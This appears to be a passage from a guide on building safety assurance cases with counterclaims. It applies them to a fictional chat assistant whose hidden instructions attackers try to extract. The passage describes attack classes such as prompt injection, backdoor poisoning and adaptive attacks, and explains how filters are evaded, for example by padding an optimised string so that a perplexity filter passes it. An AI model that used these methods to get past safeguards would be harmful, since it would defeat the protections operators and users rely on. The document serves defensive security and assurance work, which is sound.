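A critic can dispute a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Toulmin's account of argument allowed for exceptions, which he called rebuttals. In his example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. The philosopher John Pollock later used "rebutting" for a reason to think that the conclusion is false, and "undercutting" for a reason to think that the premises do not support it. Later writers on argument added "undermining"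 for an attack on a premise or an item of evidence.

In SCSC's example of rebutting, a critic could answer the claim "Failure Mode X has never occurred" with a report of an incident in which it did. In its example of undercutting, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph, and a critic replies that the car is on a private road. The car is still going at 80 mph, but its speed is no longer a good reason for the conclusion. If the critic had instead said that the speed camera was faulty, that would have been undermining.

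The company's claim about the filter is open to all three:

| Objection | Target | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in mixed character sets pass the input filter (CG1) | G3 | Rebutting | Evidence that the filter blocks these requests, after a change to it if necessary |
| The model may have refused requests that the filter let through | The link from G3 to Sn2 | Undercutting | Filter logs showing that it blocked the 300 attempts |
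| The testers' marking program missed paraphrases of the instructions | Sn2 | Undermining | A new marking of the 300 responses |

Another 3,000 tests of the same kind, even with no recorded disclosures, would resolve none of these objections. The requests described in CG1 would still get through, the tests would still measure disclosure although G3 is about the filter, and the marking program would still miss paraphrases. A company that sees only "reviewer doubts the filter claim" might well run those tests anyway.

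The target also determines what a successful objection damages. If CG1 succeeds, G3 is false as worded. If the objection to the link succeeds, G3 may well be true, but the company has to find other evidence for it. If the objection to Sn2 succeeds, any other goals that cite the same report may also lose support. SCSC warns that people too easily challenge a valid solution when they really object to how the author used it. If the report's only fault is that it does not show that the filter works, a cross over Sn2 would wrongly discredit it everywhere it is cited.

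When several goals together support another goal, SCSC treats the links as one indivisible step, so a critic cannot challenge one link on its own. The critic has to challenge the strategy instead, and if there is none, someone has to insert one first. The company's argument already has a strategy, S1, which divides requests into direct and obfuscated ones, so a reviewer worried about instructions that an attacker plants in a web page would challenge S1.

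CG3 is an undercutting objection to the step from the retest report to CG2. It does not contradict CG2, because the updated filter might block adapted requests even though nobody has tried any. The notation allows the company's arrow from CG3 to CG2, but a reader could take it to mean that the updated filter fails. An arrow to the link between the report and CG2 would be more precise. The company can answer CG3 by testing adapted requests. If some get through, it will have a new rebutting counterclaim against CG2.

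The standard uses these words in two conflicting ways. SCSC's advice to reviewers follows Pollock, but its guidance on the dialectic extension calls any challenge by a goal a rebuttal and any challenge by a solution undercutting, whatever the target. Under the second usage, a counterclaim against a strategy is a "rebuttal" even though it attacks an inference. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and intends to remove it in the next version. Pollock's usage is more helpful because the diagram already shows whether a challenge is a goal or a solution, but not what kind of doubt it raises.

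Reviewers could keep undercutting an assurance case indefinitely, because almost every step in it is inductive and a critic can always imagine circumstances in which the evidence is sound but the conclusion is false. SCSC therefore asks reviewers to use some judgement. It recommends that they stop looking for challenges once they have completed a systematic process, and it refers readers to its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021).

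### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

In GSN, counterclaims are an optional addition to a supporting argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, in which the whole argument consists of answering objections. The author lists the reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate them, and confidence in the claim grows with each one eliminated. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false.

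They illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. The author starts with the claim that the light is OK, sets against it the claim that the light is faulty, and refutes everything that could make it faulty. Suppose F means that the light is faulty, and B, S and W mean that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are faulty. The author shows that B, S and W are all false. To conclude that F is false, the author also needs

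F → (B or S or W),

which means that every faulty light has at least one of these faults. The reverse, that any of these faults makes the light faulty, is obviously true but does not help. Someone who relied on it would commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which Bloomfield and colleagues warn about. The argument therefore depends on having a complete list.

A list can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. In a longer version of the example, a critic accepts that the bulb, switch and wiring all work but objects that any of them might soon wear out. The author had taken "OK" to mean "OK now". For the assistant, the company could list mixed character sets, unusual spellings and other known disguises, and eliminate each by testing. But attackers keep inventing disguises, so even a complete list may be out of date next month.

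The method makes authors look for ways a system could fail, as Haddon-Cave wanted. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of its successful use on real systems, but they prefer a positive argument with objections attached, as in Assurance 2.0, which their report describes.

In Assurance 2.0, a critic can begin with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone later dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a more specific claim, called a defeater, and investigates it in a subcase, a small assurance case of its own. If a sound subcase sustains the defeater, the developers must either change the argument, and possibly the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk and justify that it is insignificant. If the subcase refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the developers can keep the defeater and its subcase as a comment for anyone who later has the same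 worry.

One way to refute a defeater is with another defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this can become an empty exchange, in which one side asserts A, the other asserts not-A, and the first replies with not-not-A. They recommend that the reply usually dispute something in the subcase beneath the defeater. CG2 comes close to an empty exchange, because "the filter blocks them" is nearly the denial of "they pass the filter". It avoids becoming one because it is based on new information that the engineers changed the filter and tested it again.

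Assurance 2.0 would record the change differently. The red-team log sustains CG1, so the company has to fix the filter and revise the argument. It can then mark CG1 as addressed, with a note on what was wrong and how the engineers fixed it, or rewrite the subcase under CG1 to show that the objection fails against the new filter. The note seems easier to follow because it records that CG1 was once true. In the company's GSN diagram, CG1 has a cross if CG2 succeeds, so a later reader could easily conclude that the red team made a mistake.

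In GSN, a counterclaim can point to a link between boxes, while a defeater in Assurance 2.0 can point only to a box. This restriction matters little, because each reasoning step in Assurance 2.0 has its own box with a written justification, and a critic can challenge the step by pointing to that box.

Assurance 2.0 is much stricter than GSN about unanswered doubts. A claim with an open doubt counts as unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the doubt, and so does every claim above it, up to the top claim. The case remains officially open until the developers address the doubt. In GSN, the company could publish its diagram with CG3 unanswered and no cross on G1, but under Assurance 2.0 it would first have to test adapted attacks and act on the results, or explain in writing why the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

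## Turning a threat into a counterclaim and answering it

Counterclaim CG1 was easy to write because the red team had already sent requests past the filter. Companies usually hear about threats in a vaguer form, such as a conference talk or an engineer's worry that "someone will get the instructions out". Someone has to restate the worry as a claim that could be false before drawing a dashed arrow from it.

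### Writing the counterclaim

The work takes five steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Word the attack as a claim: who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, what they make the system do, and how often.
3. Choose the element or link that the claim disputes.
4. Attach the evidence for the claim, or show that there is none yet.
5. Record the response and the reasons for it.

Most of the threat model's vocabulary comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, what the attacker wants to violate, what the attacker can control, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about the system. The company's attacker is black-box, with access only to the chat window for one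 afternoon. The categories don't cover how many attempts the attacker gets, so the company sets the number at 100 for the afternoon.

The company words the attack as CG4:

> An attacker with only the chat window and 100 attempts has at least a one-in-ten chance of making release 4 disclose its hidden instructions.

"The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" would be a bad counterclaim, because it is true of almost any language model and no test could show it to be false. Published counterclaims can be nearly as vague. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) describe one about extracting system instructions, which they say "can sometimes lead to unexpected LLM behavior". That wording is enough to flag a weakness in a sketch of an argument, but one success in a million attempts would make it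 true.

G1 allows no disclosures, so a single confirmed one would contradict it. CG4 includes a rate because no finite amount of testing could refute it otherwise. The rate would matter more if the company changed G1 to allow rare disclosures, since a counterclaim of one success in 1,000 does not conflict with a goal of fewer than one in 100. The company also has to define "disclose", which it has avoided so far. It decides that conveying the substance of an instruction in any wording counts as disclosure.

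Unlike CG1, which is about the filter, CG4 is about what the whole assistant discloses, so it challenges G1.

Nobody has tested CG4 yet. SCSC allows a counterclaim to carry the same marks as any other goal, so the company can put a hollow diamond under CG4 to show that it still needs evidence. That evidence should cover the version attacked, the settings, the judge, and both failed and successful attempts. The diagram can describe the attack in general terms while the log with the working prompts stays restricted.

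In the last step, the company writes down who decided what, when, and on what evidence, because a cross shows only the outcome. SCSC also lets reviewers keep a separate goal structure as the formal record of a review, which may suit an auditor better than a main diagram full of old disputes.

### Which element each attack challenges

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. The assistant contains both if its input filter is a classifier. These are the main classes, with the part of the company's argument that each would usually challenge:

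| Attack class | What the attacker does | Example of a counterclaim | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it | One disguised request in 20 passes the input filter as harmless | G3 |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | The model discloses its instructions whenever a request contains a planted phrase | The link from G2 to Sn1, or Sn1 itself |
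| Model extraction | Uses queries to learn about the model's weights or architecture | A user can build a close copy of the model from its answers | A1 |
| Data extraction, including prompt extraction | Makes the model reveal training data or hidden instructions | CG4 | G1 |
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override the developer's | Users can talk the model out of refusing direct requests | G2 |
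| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in material that the model reads | A web page can make the assistant disclose its instructions | S1 |

Poisoning is the hardest of these to deal with because it can make the test evidence unreliable. In a backdoor attack, someone trains the model to misbehave when an input contains a particular pattern. The refusal test report would still be accurate, since none of the 200 direct requests contained the pattern, but it would no longer support G2. If the attacker also tampered with the test set or its labels, the report itself would be wrong. Checking that the tested model is identical to the deployed one would not help, because both copies would contain the backdoor. The company needs other evidence, such as records of where the training data came from and who could change it.

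The company worded A1, "Users cannot access the model's weights", too narrowly to cover model extraction. A user who builds a close copy from the assistant's answers has not accessed the weights, so A1 remains true. But that user can now run the copy on their own computer to search for attacks, which A1 was supposed to rule out. The company should reword A1 to cover copies, so that the counterclaim challenges something the argument relies on.

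An attack's target can't be determined from its name alone. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and only a privacy attack would threaten G1. An attack that only slows the assistant down belongs in a different argument. Vassilev and colleagues' identifiers are useful for cross-references (prompt extraction is NISTAML.035), but it is worth checking the correction notes first, because in June 2025 the publisher recorded an error on the first page of the index.

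### A threat as a subgoal or as a counterclaim

Security engineers were drawing threats as attack trees long before GSN had counterclaims. An attack tree has the attacker's aim at the top, here "Obtain the hidden instructions", and the routes to it underneath. The attacker might disguise a request, plant one in a web page or steal the configuration file. Some routes have several steps that must all succeed, such as getting a request past the filter and then getting the model to answer it. The defender has to block at least one step on every route.

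A security assurance case adds evidence that the defences work, which an attack tree does not contain. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes these as assurance cases whose claims are about security, and notes that the automotive standard ISO 21434 requires cybersecurity arguments. Authors commonly argue over a list of threats, with a goal for each and an explicit assumption that the list includes every relevant threat. The company could likewise put the goal "Requests in mixed character sets do not lead to disclosure" under a strategy that covers every threat on its list.

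SCSC's example template uses the same structure for hazards. It includes an assumption that the developer has found all the system's hazards and a separate claim that the developer has found every way the software could contribute to each one. A security argument needs a similar claim, because "disguised requests" is one entry on a threat list but covers an unlimited number of disguises.

A reader can find gaps in coverage by comparing the list with a taxonomy and noticing, for example, that nobody has dealt with poisoning. The list is much less useful for showing which threats caused problems. The goal "Threat 7 is mitigated" looks the same whether the red team failed to exploit the threat or succeeded twice before the engineers found a fix. People who write such goals also start from the answer they hope for, which is the habit Haddon-Cave criticised.

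A counterclaim has roughly the opposite strengths. CG1 shows that somebody bypassed the filter, which claim this damaged, and what the company did about it. Counterclaims can also challenge A1 or the step from Sn2 to G3, where a subgoal does not fit naturally. However, a diagram with no counterclaims might mean that a red team spent months finding nothing, or that nobody looked, and if it has 60, the supporting argument becomes hard to find.

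It makes sense for the company to keep a goal for each known threat, so that gaps are visible, and to add a counterclaim when someone has a specific reason to doubt a particular step. After the engineers fix the problem, they can add a new goal that states what the fix achieves. SCSC suggests placing it beneath the unchanged higher goal and keeping the old dispute in version control, a side argument or a layer that readers can hide.

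### What 300 failed attempts establish

The company might hope to answer CG4 with evidence it already has, at least for obfuscated requests. Sn2 refers to a report of 0 disclosures in 300 such attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of 300 failures is then (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

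(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For the 300 disguised requests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The earlier bound of 0.6 per cent used all 500 attempts, but 200 of those were direct requests, which are not evidence about disguised ones.

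If p is 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

So a clean report is compatible with an attacker who succeeds on most afternoons. The chance in CG4 is only one in ten, which corresponds to p of about 0.1 per cent. To rule that out, the company would need about 2,850 attempts without a disclosure.

Even this assumes the attempts are independent. If the testers took 30 basic disguises and made ten trivial variations of each, the ten variations of each disguise would probably succeed or fail together. The company would then have closer to 30 independent results than 300, and the bound would be closer to 10 per cent.

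The attacker's attempts are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Presumably some targets resisted nearly every attack while others failed quickly. The 63 per cent calculated from Sn2 therefore illustrates what the report fails to exclude, but is a poor forecast.

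### Why an adaptive attacker invalidates the bound

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the system's defences or answers. The 1 per cent bound does not apply to such an attacker, because it limits the average success rate over the testers' mix of requests, and an adaptive attacker moves away from that mix as soon as it stops working.

Suppose one disguise always works and appears in one in 200 of the requests the testers could have chosen. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent, well within the bound, and testers making 300 random attempts would miss the disguise about 22 per cent of the time (0.995^300). An attacker who finds it will succeed every time they use it, and so will anyone they share it with.

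*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks designed specifically for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that relied on extra wording in the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1 per cent on a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95 per cent. Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker. One detector let through 76 per cent of attacks from a search that used no information about how it worked, and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

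Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. CG4 is about an attacker with 100 attempts, so their percentages do not apply to it. But they do show that a low score on fixed attacks is very weak evidence about determined attackers.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a tighter budget of up to 64 attempts. They tested seven models as browser agents, which read web pages and act for a user, on 1,024 tasks. Most of their starting attacks were injections found on real websites. The starting attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks without changes. When attacks were retried and revised based on the agent's behaviour, the rate rose to 30.66 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23 per cent for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81 and 95.41 per cent for the other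 five.

Some of that rise comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at the original 0.49 per cent would succeed on about 27 per cent of tasks, so adaptation seems to have added a lot. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation from 2.05 per cent gives 73 per cent, more than twice what the attacks achieved. Extrapolating from the fixed-attack scores therefore gives too low a figure for GPT-5.5 and too high a figure for Sonnet 5. Those scores also ranked the two models wrongly, since GPT-5.5 looked safer until the attacks adapted.

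*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the chat assistant. The researchers put three secrets in the hidden instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and built an automated attacker that learned from each round of ten attempts. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, most of the defences looked strong. None had leaked everything, although the worst leak had scored 0.7 out of 1. One defence, which put security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked something in only 0.4 per cent of attempts, but it collapsed in round 277.

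When a defence broke, the attacker had got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then extracted most or all of the secrets in a single response. A small constant chance of success per attempt could also produce this pattern, so the timing alone does not show how much the attacker's learning mattered. But a test that stopped at 300 attempts, as the company's did, would have ended before any of these defences broke.

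Fixed attacks are becoming less informative as models improve. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 block almost all fixed obfuscation, and that most of the remaining successes come from adaptive attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks people wrote for a public contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time when reused on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that groups of cooperating AI agents can still devise injections that work. The test behind Sn2 uses a fixed set of obfuscated requests, so it is close to the easiest test a current model could face.

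Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks can also exaggerate the difference between them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50.0 per cent under adaptive attack for defences that had low rates under fixed attack. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

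The company can get a usable bound by counting successful testers instead of successful attempts. It could ask 29 testers to attack the assistant separately, each with 100 attempts and free to adapt. If none succeed, it can reject a one-in-ten chance of success per tester at the 95 per cent level, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. This takes 2,900 attempts, only 50 more than before, and the calculation no longer assumes that p stays constant within an afternoon. The result would refute CG4 for attackers like the testers. A more skilful attacker might still get through, so the company should choose good testers and tell them how the filter works.

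### Four ways to respond

Suppose a user posts on a forum what they say are the model's hidden instructions, and a reviewer cites the post as evidence for a counterclaim against G2. The company compares the post with the real instructions and finds that the model made the text up. It attaches the comparison to refute the counterclaim and crosses the counterclaim out. Such disputes are easier to settle if the instructions contain a unique string that the model could not invent. Deep and colleagues gave their secrets the most weight in scoring because an ordinary phrase such as "be helpful" could appear in any response.

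A failed attack does not refute a counterclaim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method to protect AI agents from prompt injection, tried to run an adaptive attack against that method and several other defences. In most configurations the attack program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* correctly treats this as no evidence of robustness, because the program may have been too weak to find attacks that work.

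**The company could add a guardrail and new evidence.** The guardrail could be an output filter that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, only configurations with such a filter never leaked, and they report 0 leaks in 15,000 attacks. Under the 3/n rule, that would give a bound of 0.02 per cent. But their filter and scoring program both looked for exact text, so both would have missed a paraphrase, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them also work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

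The filter would therefore support a goal about repeating the instructions word for word, but CG4 would stand because it counts paraphrases. *Just Ask* (2026) measured extraction by similarity of meaning on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the model not to reveal its instructions reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the real instructions by only 6.0 per cent on average. A detailed description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4 per cent, from 0.719 to 0.587. The company cannot tell from a score of 0.587 how many secrets got out, but the score is far from showing that none did.

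A new guardrail also brings new claims to defend. Among the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues used as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it still flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages as attacks. If the company's filter made this mistake as often, the assistant would refuse many ordinary users. The evidence must also match the claim. Good detection scores would not show that the assistant resists injected instructions, because in 74 per cent of the cases where a model obeyed one, the same model had recognised the page as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately.

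Developers usually have to revise their first guardrail. Momcilovic and colleagues show a developer building a filter from a rough initial estimate, adding a counterclaim about the filter's errors, and then revising the strategy using what they have learned. When a weakness can be fixed only if the model's supplier retrains it, they suggest limiting what the application accepts until there is a better answer.

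The company can answer a counterclaim by **narrowing the goal or its context**. *RAISED* explicitly limits its claim to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model, and leaves adaptive attacks as an open question. The company could likewise change G3 to cover only the disguises it tested. That would be honest but not much use, because G1 would still state that no user obtains the instructions and G3 would no longer support it. The company has to restrict G1 in the same way and ask whether the narrower claim still matters to anyone.

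Narrowing a claim works better when the restriction matches how people use the system. VentureBeat reports that no injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 per cent. A developer could reasonably limit a claim to the coding environment if the product confines the model to it. A developer that writes "no web access" in C1 to remove a counterclaim about planted instructions has to switch web access off in the product.

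The company can **accept a stated residual risk** if it decides that a patient attacker will probably get the instructions eventually. Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, and one of their counterclaims concerns an attack they think is likely to remain despite the guardrails. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends so heavily on the application. Whoever is responsible for the product should decide whether to accept the risk.

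If the company accepts the risk, it must give up G1, which claims that disclosures do not happen. A better top goal would be "Disclosure of the hidden instructions would not expose credentials or personal data". The company can support this goal by removing such material from the instructions, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, and by having someone check each new version. CG4 may still be true, but it no longer contradicts the top goal. The record should state what an attacker could obtain, what harm would follow, who accepted the risk and when they will review it. It should also require a new decision before anyone adds something confidential to the instructions.

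## Published arguments for language models and other learned systems

Researchers have published arguments for language models similar to the one for the fictional chat assistant. In two papers from 2024, a team of five from IBM and fortiss, a research institute in Munich, drew attacks as counterclaims in GSN. In the shorter paper, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues connect a small argument to a store of data about attacks. In the longer one, Momcilovic and colleagues present separate arguments for natural-language and programming tasks and relate both to European law.

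The longer paper counts any input as an attack if it may lead to output that the developer of the model or of the application did not intend. The user's motive does not matter, so G1 is false even if someone pastes garbled text into the chat window and receives the hidden instructions by accident.

### The natural-language case

These are the main elements of the natural-language argument, as Momcilovic and colleagues describe them:

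| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| G2, goal | The system handles a variety of language tasks robustly |
| CG2A, counterclaim | Extracting system instructions from character sets can cause unexpected behaviour |
| S2, strategy | Focus on common patterns of adversarial prompts |
| G2.1, goal | The system mitigates manual attacks, such as jailbreaks |
| S2.1, strategy | Identify and filter character sets and sequences that attackers could exploit |
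| G2.2, goal | The system mitigates automatic attacks, such as gradient-based optimisation |
| G2.2.1, goal | Perplexity filters detect and mitigate inputs likely to cause unexpected output |
| G2.2.2, goal | Paraphrasing filters reformulate inputs with a high chance of exploiting the model |
| CG2B, counterclaim | Approximate model inversion is likely to remain a challenge |

The worry in CG2A matches experiments in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* by Geiping and colleagues (2024), which the team drew on. According to Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues' summary, harmless-looking prompts containing particular characters, such as Chinese or Latin ones, could induce a chosen response from many open-source models in most tests. An attack succeeded if, for example, the model swore or revealed its hidden instructions. The models included the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama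 2, released in 2023. The results were a good reason to doubt a product built on such a model in 2024. They are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which block almost all fixed obfuscation, so a company that wants to use CG2A today needs to repeat the experiment on its own system.

In gradient-based optimisation, the attacker calculates which changes to a prompt would make the unwanted response more likely, applies them and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish, and a perplexity filter takes advantage of this. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

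PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Suppose ordinary requests score about 20, a string from an automated search scores 5,000, and the filter blocks anything above 100. The filter will block the string if it is sent alone. But if the attacker puts 20 tokens of the string after 200 tokens of ordinary text, the whole prompt scores only about 33 and gets through. The developer could score short stretches of the prompt separately, but this would block more harmless requests that contain part numbers or a mixture of languages. A persuasive request in plain English has a low perplexity however the developer measures it, so G2.2.1 can support only the goal about automatic attacks.

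A paraphrasing filter rewrites the prompt before the model processes it. This breaks attacks that depend on an exact sequence of characters, but attacks that work through their meaning may survive because a good paraphrase keeps that meaning.

When a developer revises a filter, Momcilovic and colleagues keep both versions in the diagram, so a reader can see what changed and why. S2.2.1A is the strategy for the first version, CG2.2.1 describes its errors, and S2.2.1B is the revised strategy.

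CG2B concerns an attacker who works backwards from the output they want to a prompt that produces it. The team expects this problem to remain but keeps G2 at the top of the argument. S2 has a similar weakness, since an argument over common attack patterns can't establish robustness against uncommon ones. A reviewer could add this as a counterclaim to S2 without running any tests.

### The code-translation case

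Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues use a toy example in which a model translates a function from C++ into Python. The function calculates the factorial of a number (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). The user may be an attacker or someone who doesn't know that the code has a weakness.

The argument divides robustness into claims about separate defences, under strategy S1 and goal G1.5, for the context in C1.5. G1.5.1 concerns a perplexity filter on the input. The other two subgoals concern programs that analyse the model's output. G1.5.3 covers detecting injections, in which a program executes data supplied by an attacker as a command, and G1.5.4 covers detecting code that does not sanitise (check or clean) user input.

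Counterclaim CC1.5.4 is that users of the translated function could cause problems by giving it wrong or deliberately manipulated input. For example, a typical C++ factorial function accepts only whole numbers of limited size, because C++ requires the programmer to declare a type, but a literal translation into Python accepts anything. A negative number may make a simple version call itself until Python stops it with an error, and an enormous number may occupy the computer for a very long time. If the function runs on a public website, a visitor could use such input to slow the site down.

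Under the proposed answer, the model would still return the Python function, with a warning about unsanitised input and suggested error messages to fix the problem. If a malicious injection had slipped past the input filter, the output filter would withhold the translation. This distinction makes sense because a user can repair vulnerable code before running it. But the answer to CC1.5.4 then depends on the user reading the warning and acting on it, which a critic could reasonably challenge.

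Two of the solutions in this argument, Sn1.5.1 (perplexity filtering) and Sn1.5.4 (sanitising inputs), seem to name defences where GSN calls for evidence. An argument that ends in defences describes how the developer intends to stop attacks but gives no reason to believe that the defences work.

The longer paper places this example in a larger argument. Its top goal, G0, is that the system is robust to adversarial attacks, and G1 extends this to every programming language the system supports. Solution Sn1.1 tests that a translation still works and keeps its structure, while Sn1.2 uses custom software libraries to find common vulnerabilities. The two conflict when the source code is vulnerable, because a faithful translation is then vulnerable too. Sn1.1 alone could therefore show that the model translates accurately, but not that its output is safe to run.

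Another counterclaim, CC1.5.5, is that attackers may switch context or introduce complicated edge cases that the guardrails don't cover. Momcilovic and colleagues also suggest generating counterclaims from measurements. For translation from Python to C, for example, the coverage of software tests can be measured. As users submit new kinds of code, the coverage figure could trigger a counterclaim against a goal that used to hold (CG1.5.1), or show that the system no longer needs some guardrail. That would help the company, where nobody may think to reopen G3 when users' behaviour changes. However, coverage measures only what the tests exercise, and a clever attack can go through code that the tests have covered.

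### Six layers of guardrails

Both arguments depend on several guardrails at once. Momcilovic and colleagues sort guardrails into five layers, in the order in which a request passes through an application, and add a sixth that oversees the rest:

| Layer | Examples from the paper | In the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface with the user | Access controls, CAPTCHAs, character limits, warnings | A limit on messages per account |
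| 2. Detection of adversarial input | Input filters, system instructions, rewriting of prompts | The input filter and the hidden instructions |
| 3. The model | Adversarial training, unlearning, training on human feedback | Training to refuse requests for the instructions |
| 4. Detection of unintended output | Keyword filters, human review, a second model as judge | The proposed output filter |
| 5. Interaction downstream | Confidence levels, advice on critical thinking, a sandbox for trying out code | Little that would help |
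| 6. Reasoning and reporting | Anomaly detection, early warnings, user reports, incident investigations | Logs, counterclaims and the people who review them |

The fifth layer reduces harm after the system has produced a bad output. It is useful for code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but no downstream check can help once a user has seen the hidden instructions. The company therefore has one layer fewer against extraction of those instructions than the table lists. Because system instructions belong to the second layer, an attacker who extracts them may also learn how part of the defence works.

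Momcilovic and colleagues draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident research. A hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the holes line up. For the input filter and the model, the chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(model fails, given that the filter failed).

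Suppose each of two layers of defence fails against 10 per cent of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get through both, but if the same attacks defeat both, 10 per cent get through and the second layer adds nothing. A developer who uses similar language models to screen the input and judge the output should expect some overlap in their failures. An argument over layers therefore needs a goal about how often the same attacks defeat them all, which tests of each layer on its own cannot support.

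The sixth layer exists because the team expects some attacks to succeed. Developers who buy a model often cannot inspect it, close analysis is expensive and hard to interpret, and nobody can list in advance all the combinations of inputs, outputs and connected software. Applications with memory or links to other programs give attackers more opportunities. The layer's reasoning part evaluates the guardrails over time. Its reporting part passes information to users and authorities, and collects complaints and bug reports from them. If this layer fails, incidents go unnoticed or unaddressed. Momcilovic and colleagues see assurance cases as the layer's fundamental components, a more active role than being written once for approval.

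### How far the two papers go

Both arguments are illustrations, and neither paper evaluates a deployed system. Bueno Momčilović and colleagues describe theirs as research in progress. In the shorter paper's example of stored data, a prompt called String1, which mixes Chinese and English characters, has an attack success rate of 0.5 against a Llama 2 chat model. Without the details of a test, this figure is not evidence and only shows where a number would go. Bueno Momčilović later developed the machine-readable side of the work into OntoGSN.

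The labels for counterclaims are inconsistent. The shorter paper uses CC, and the longer one uses both CC and CG, sometimes within a single argument. A person can cope with that, but a program that searches for labels beginning with CG would miss CC1.5.5.

A more serious uncertainty is how an open counterclaim affects the goal it challenges. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues take their GSN elements from version 3 of the standard, which contains the dialectic extension, but for the counterclaims they cite "community practice", with a 2022 paper on Assurance 2.0 by Bloomfield and Rushby as the reference. If CG2B, the attack that is likely to remain, is left open, G2 would be unsupported under the stricter rules of Assurance 2.0 but could still stand under GSN. A developer who copies the structure has to choose one of these rules and tell readers which.

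The longer paper covers only pretrained models that receive no further training, and Momcilovic and colleagues accept that continuous training would require new evidence about the guardrails. They also leave open whether a wrongly blocked request should count as an incident, giving the example of someone performing first aid who cannot get resuscitation instructions. For a medical assistant, that omission could matter more than any of the attacks in the diagram.

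### The EU AI Act as a claim to support

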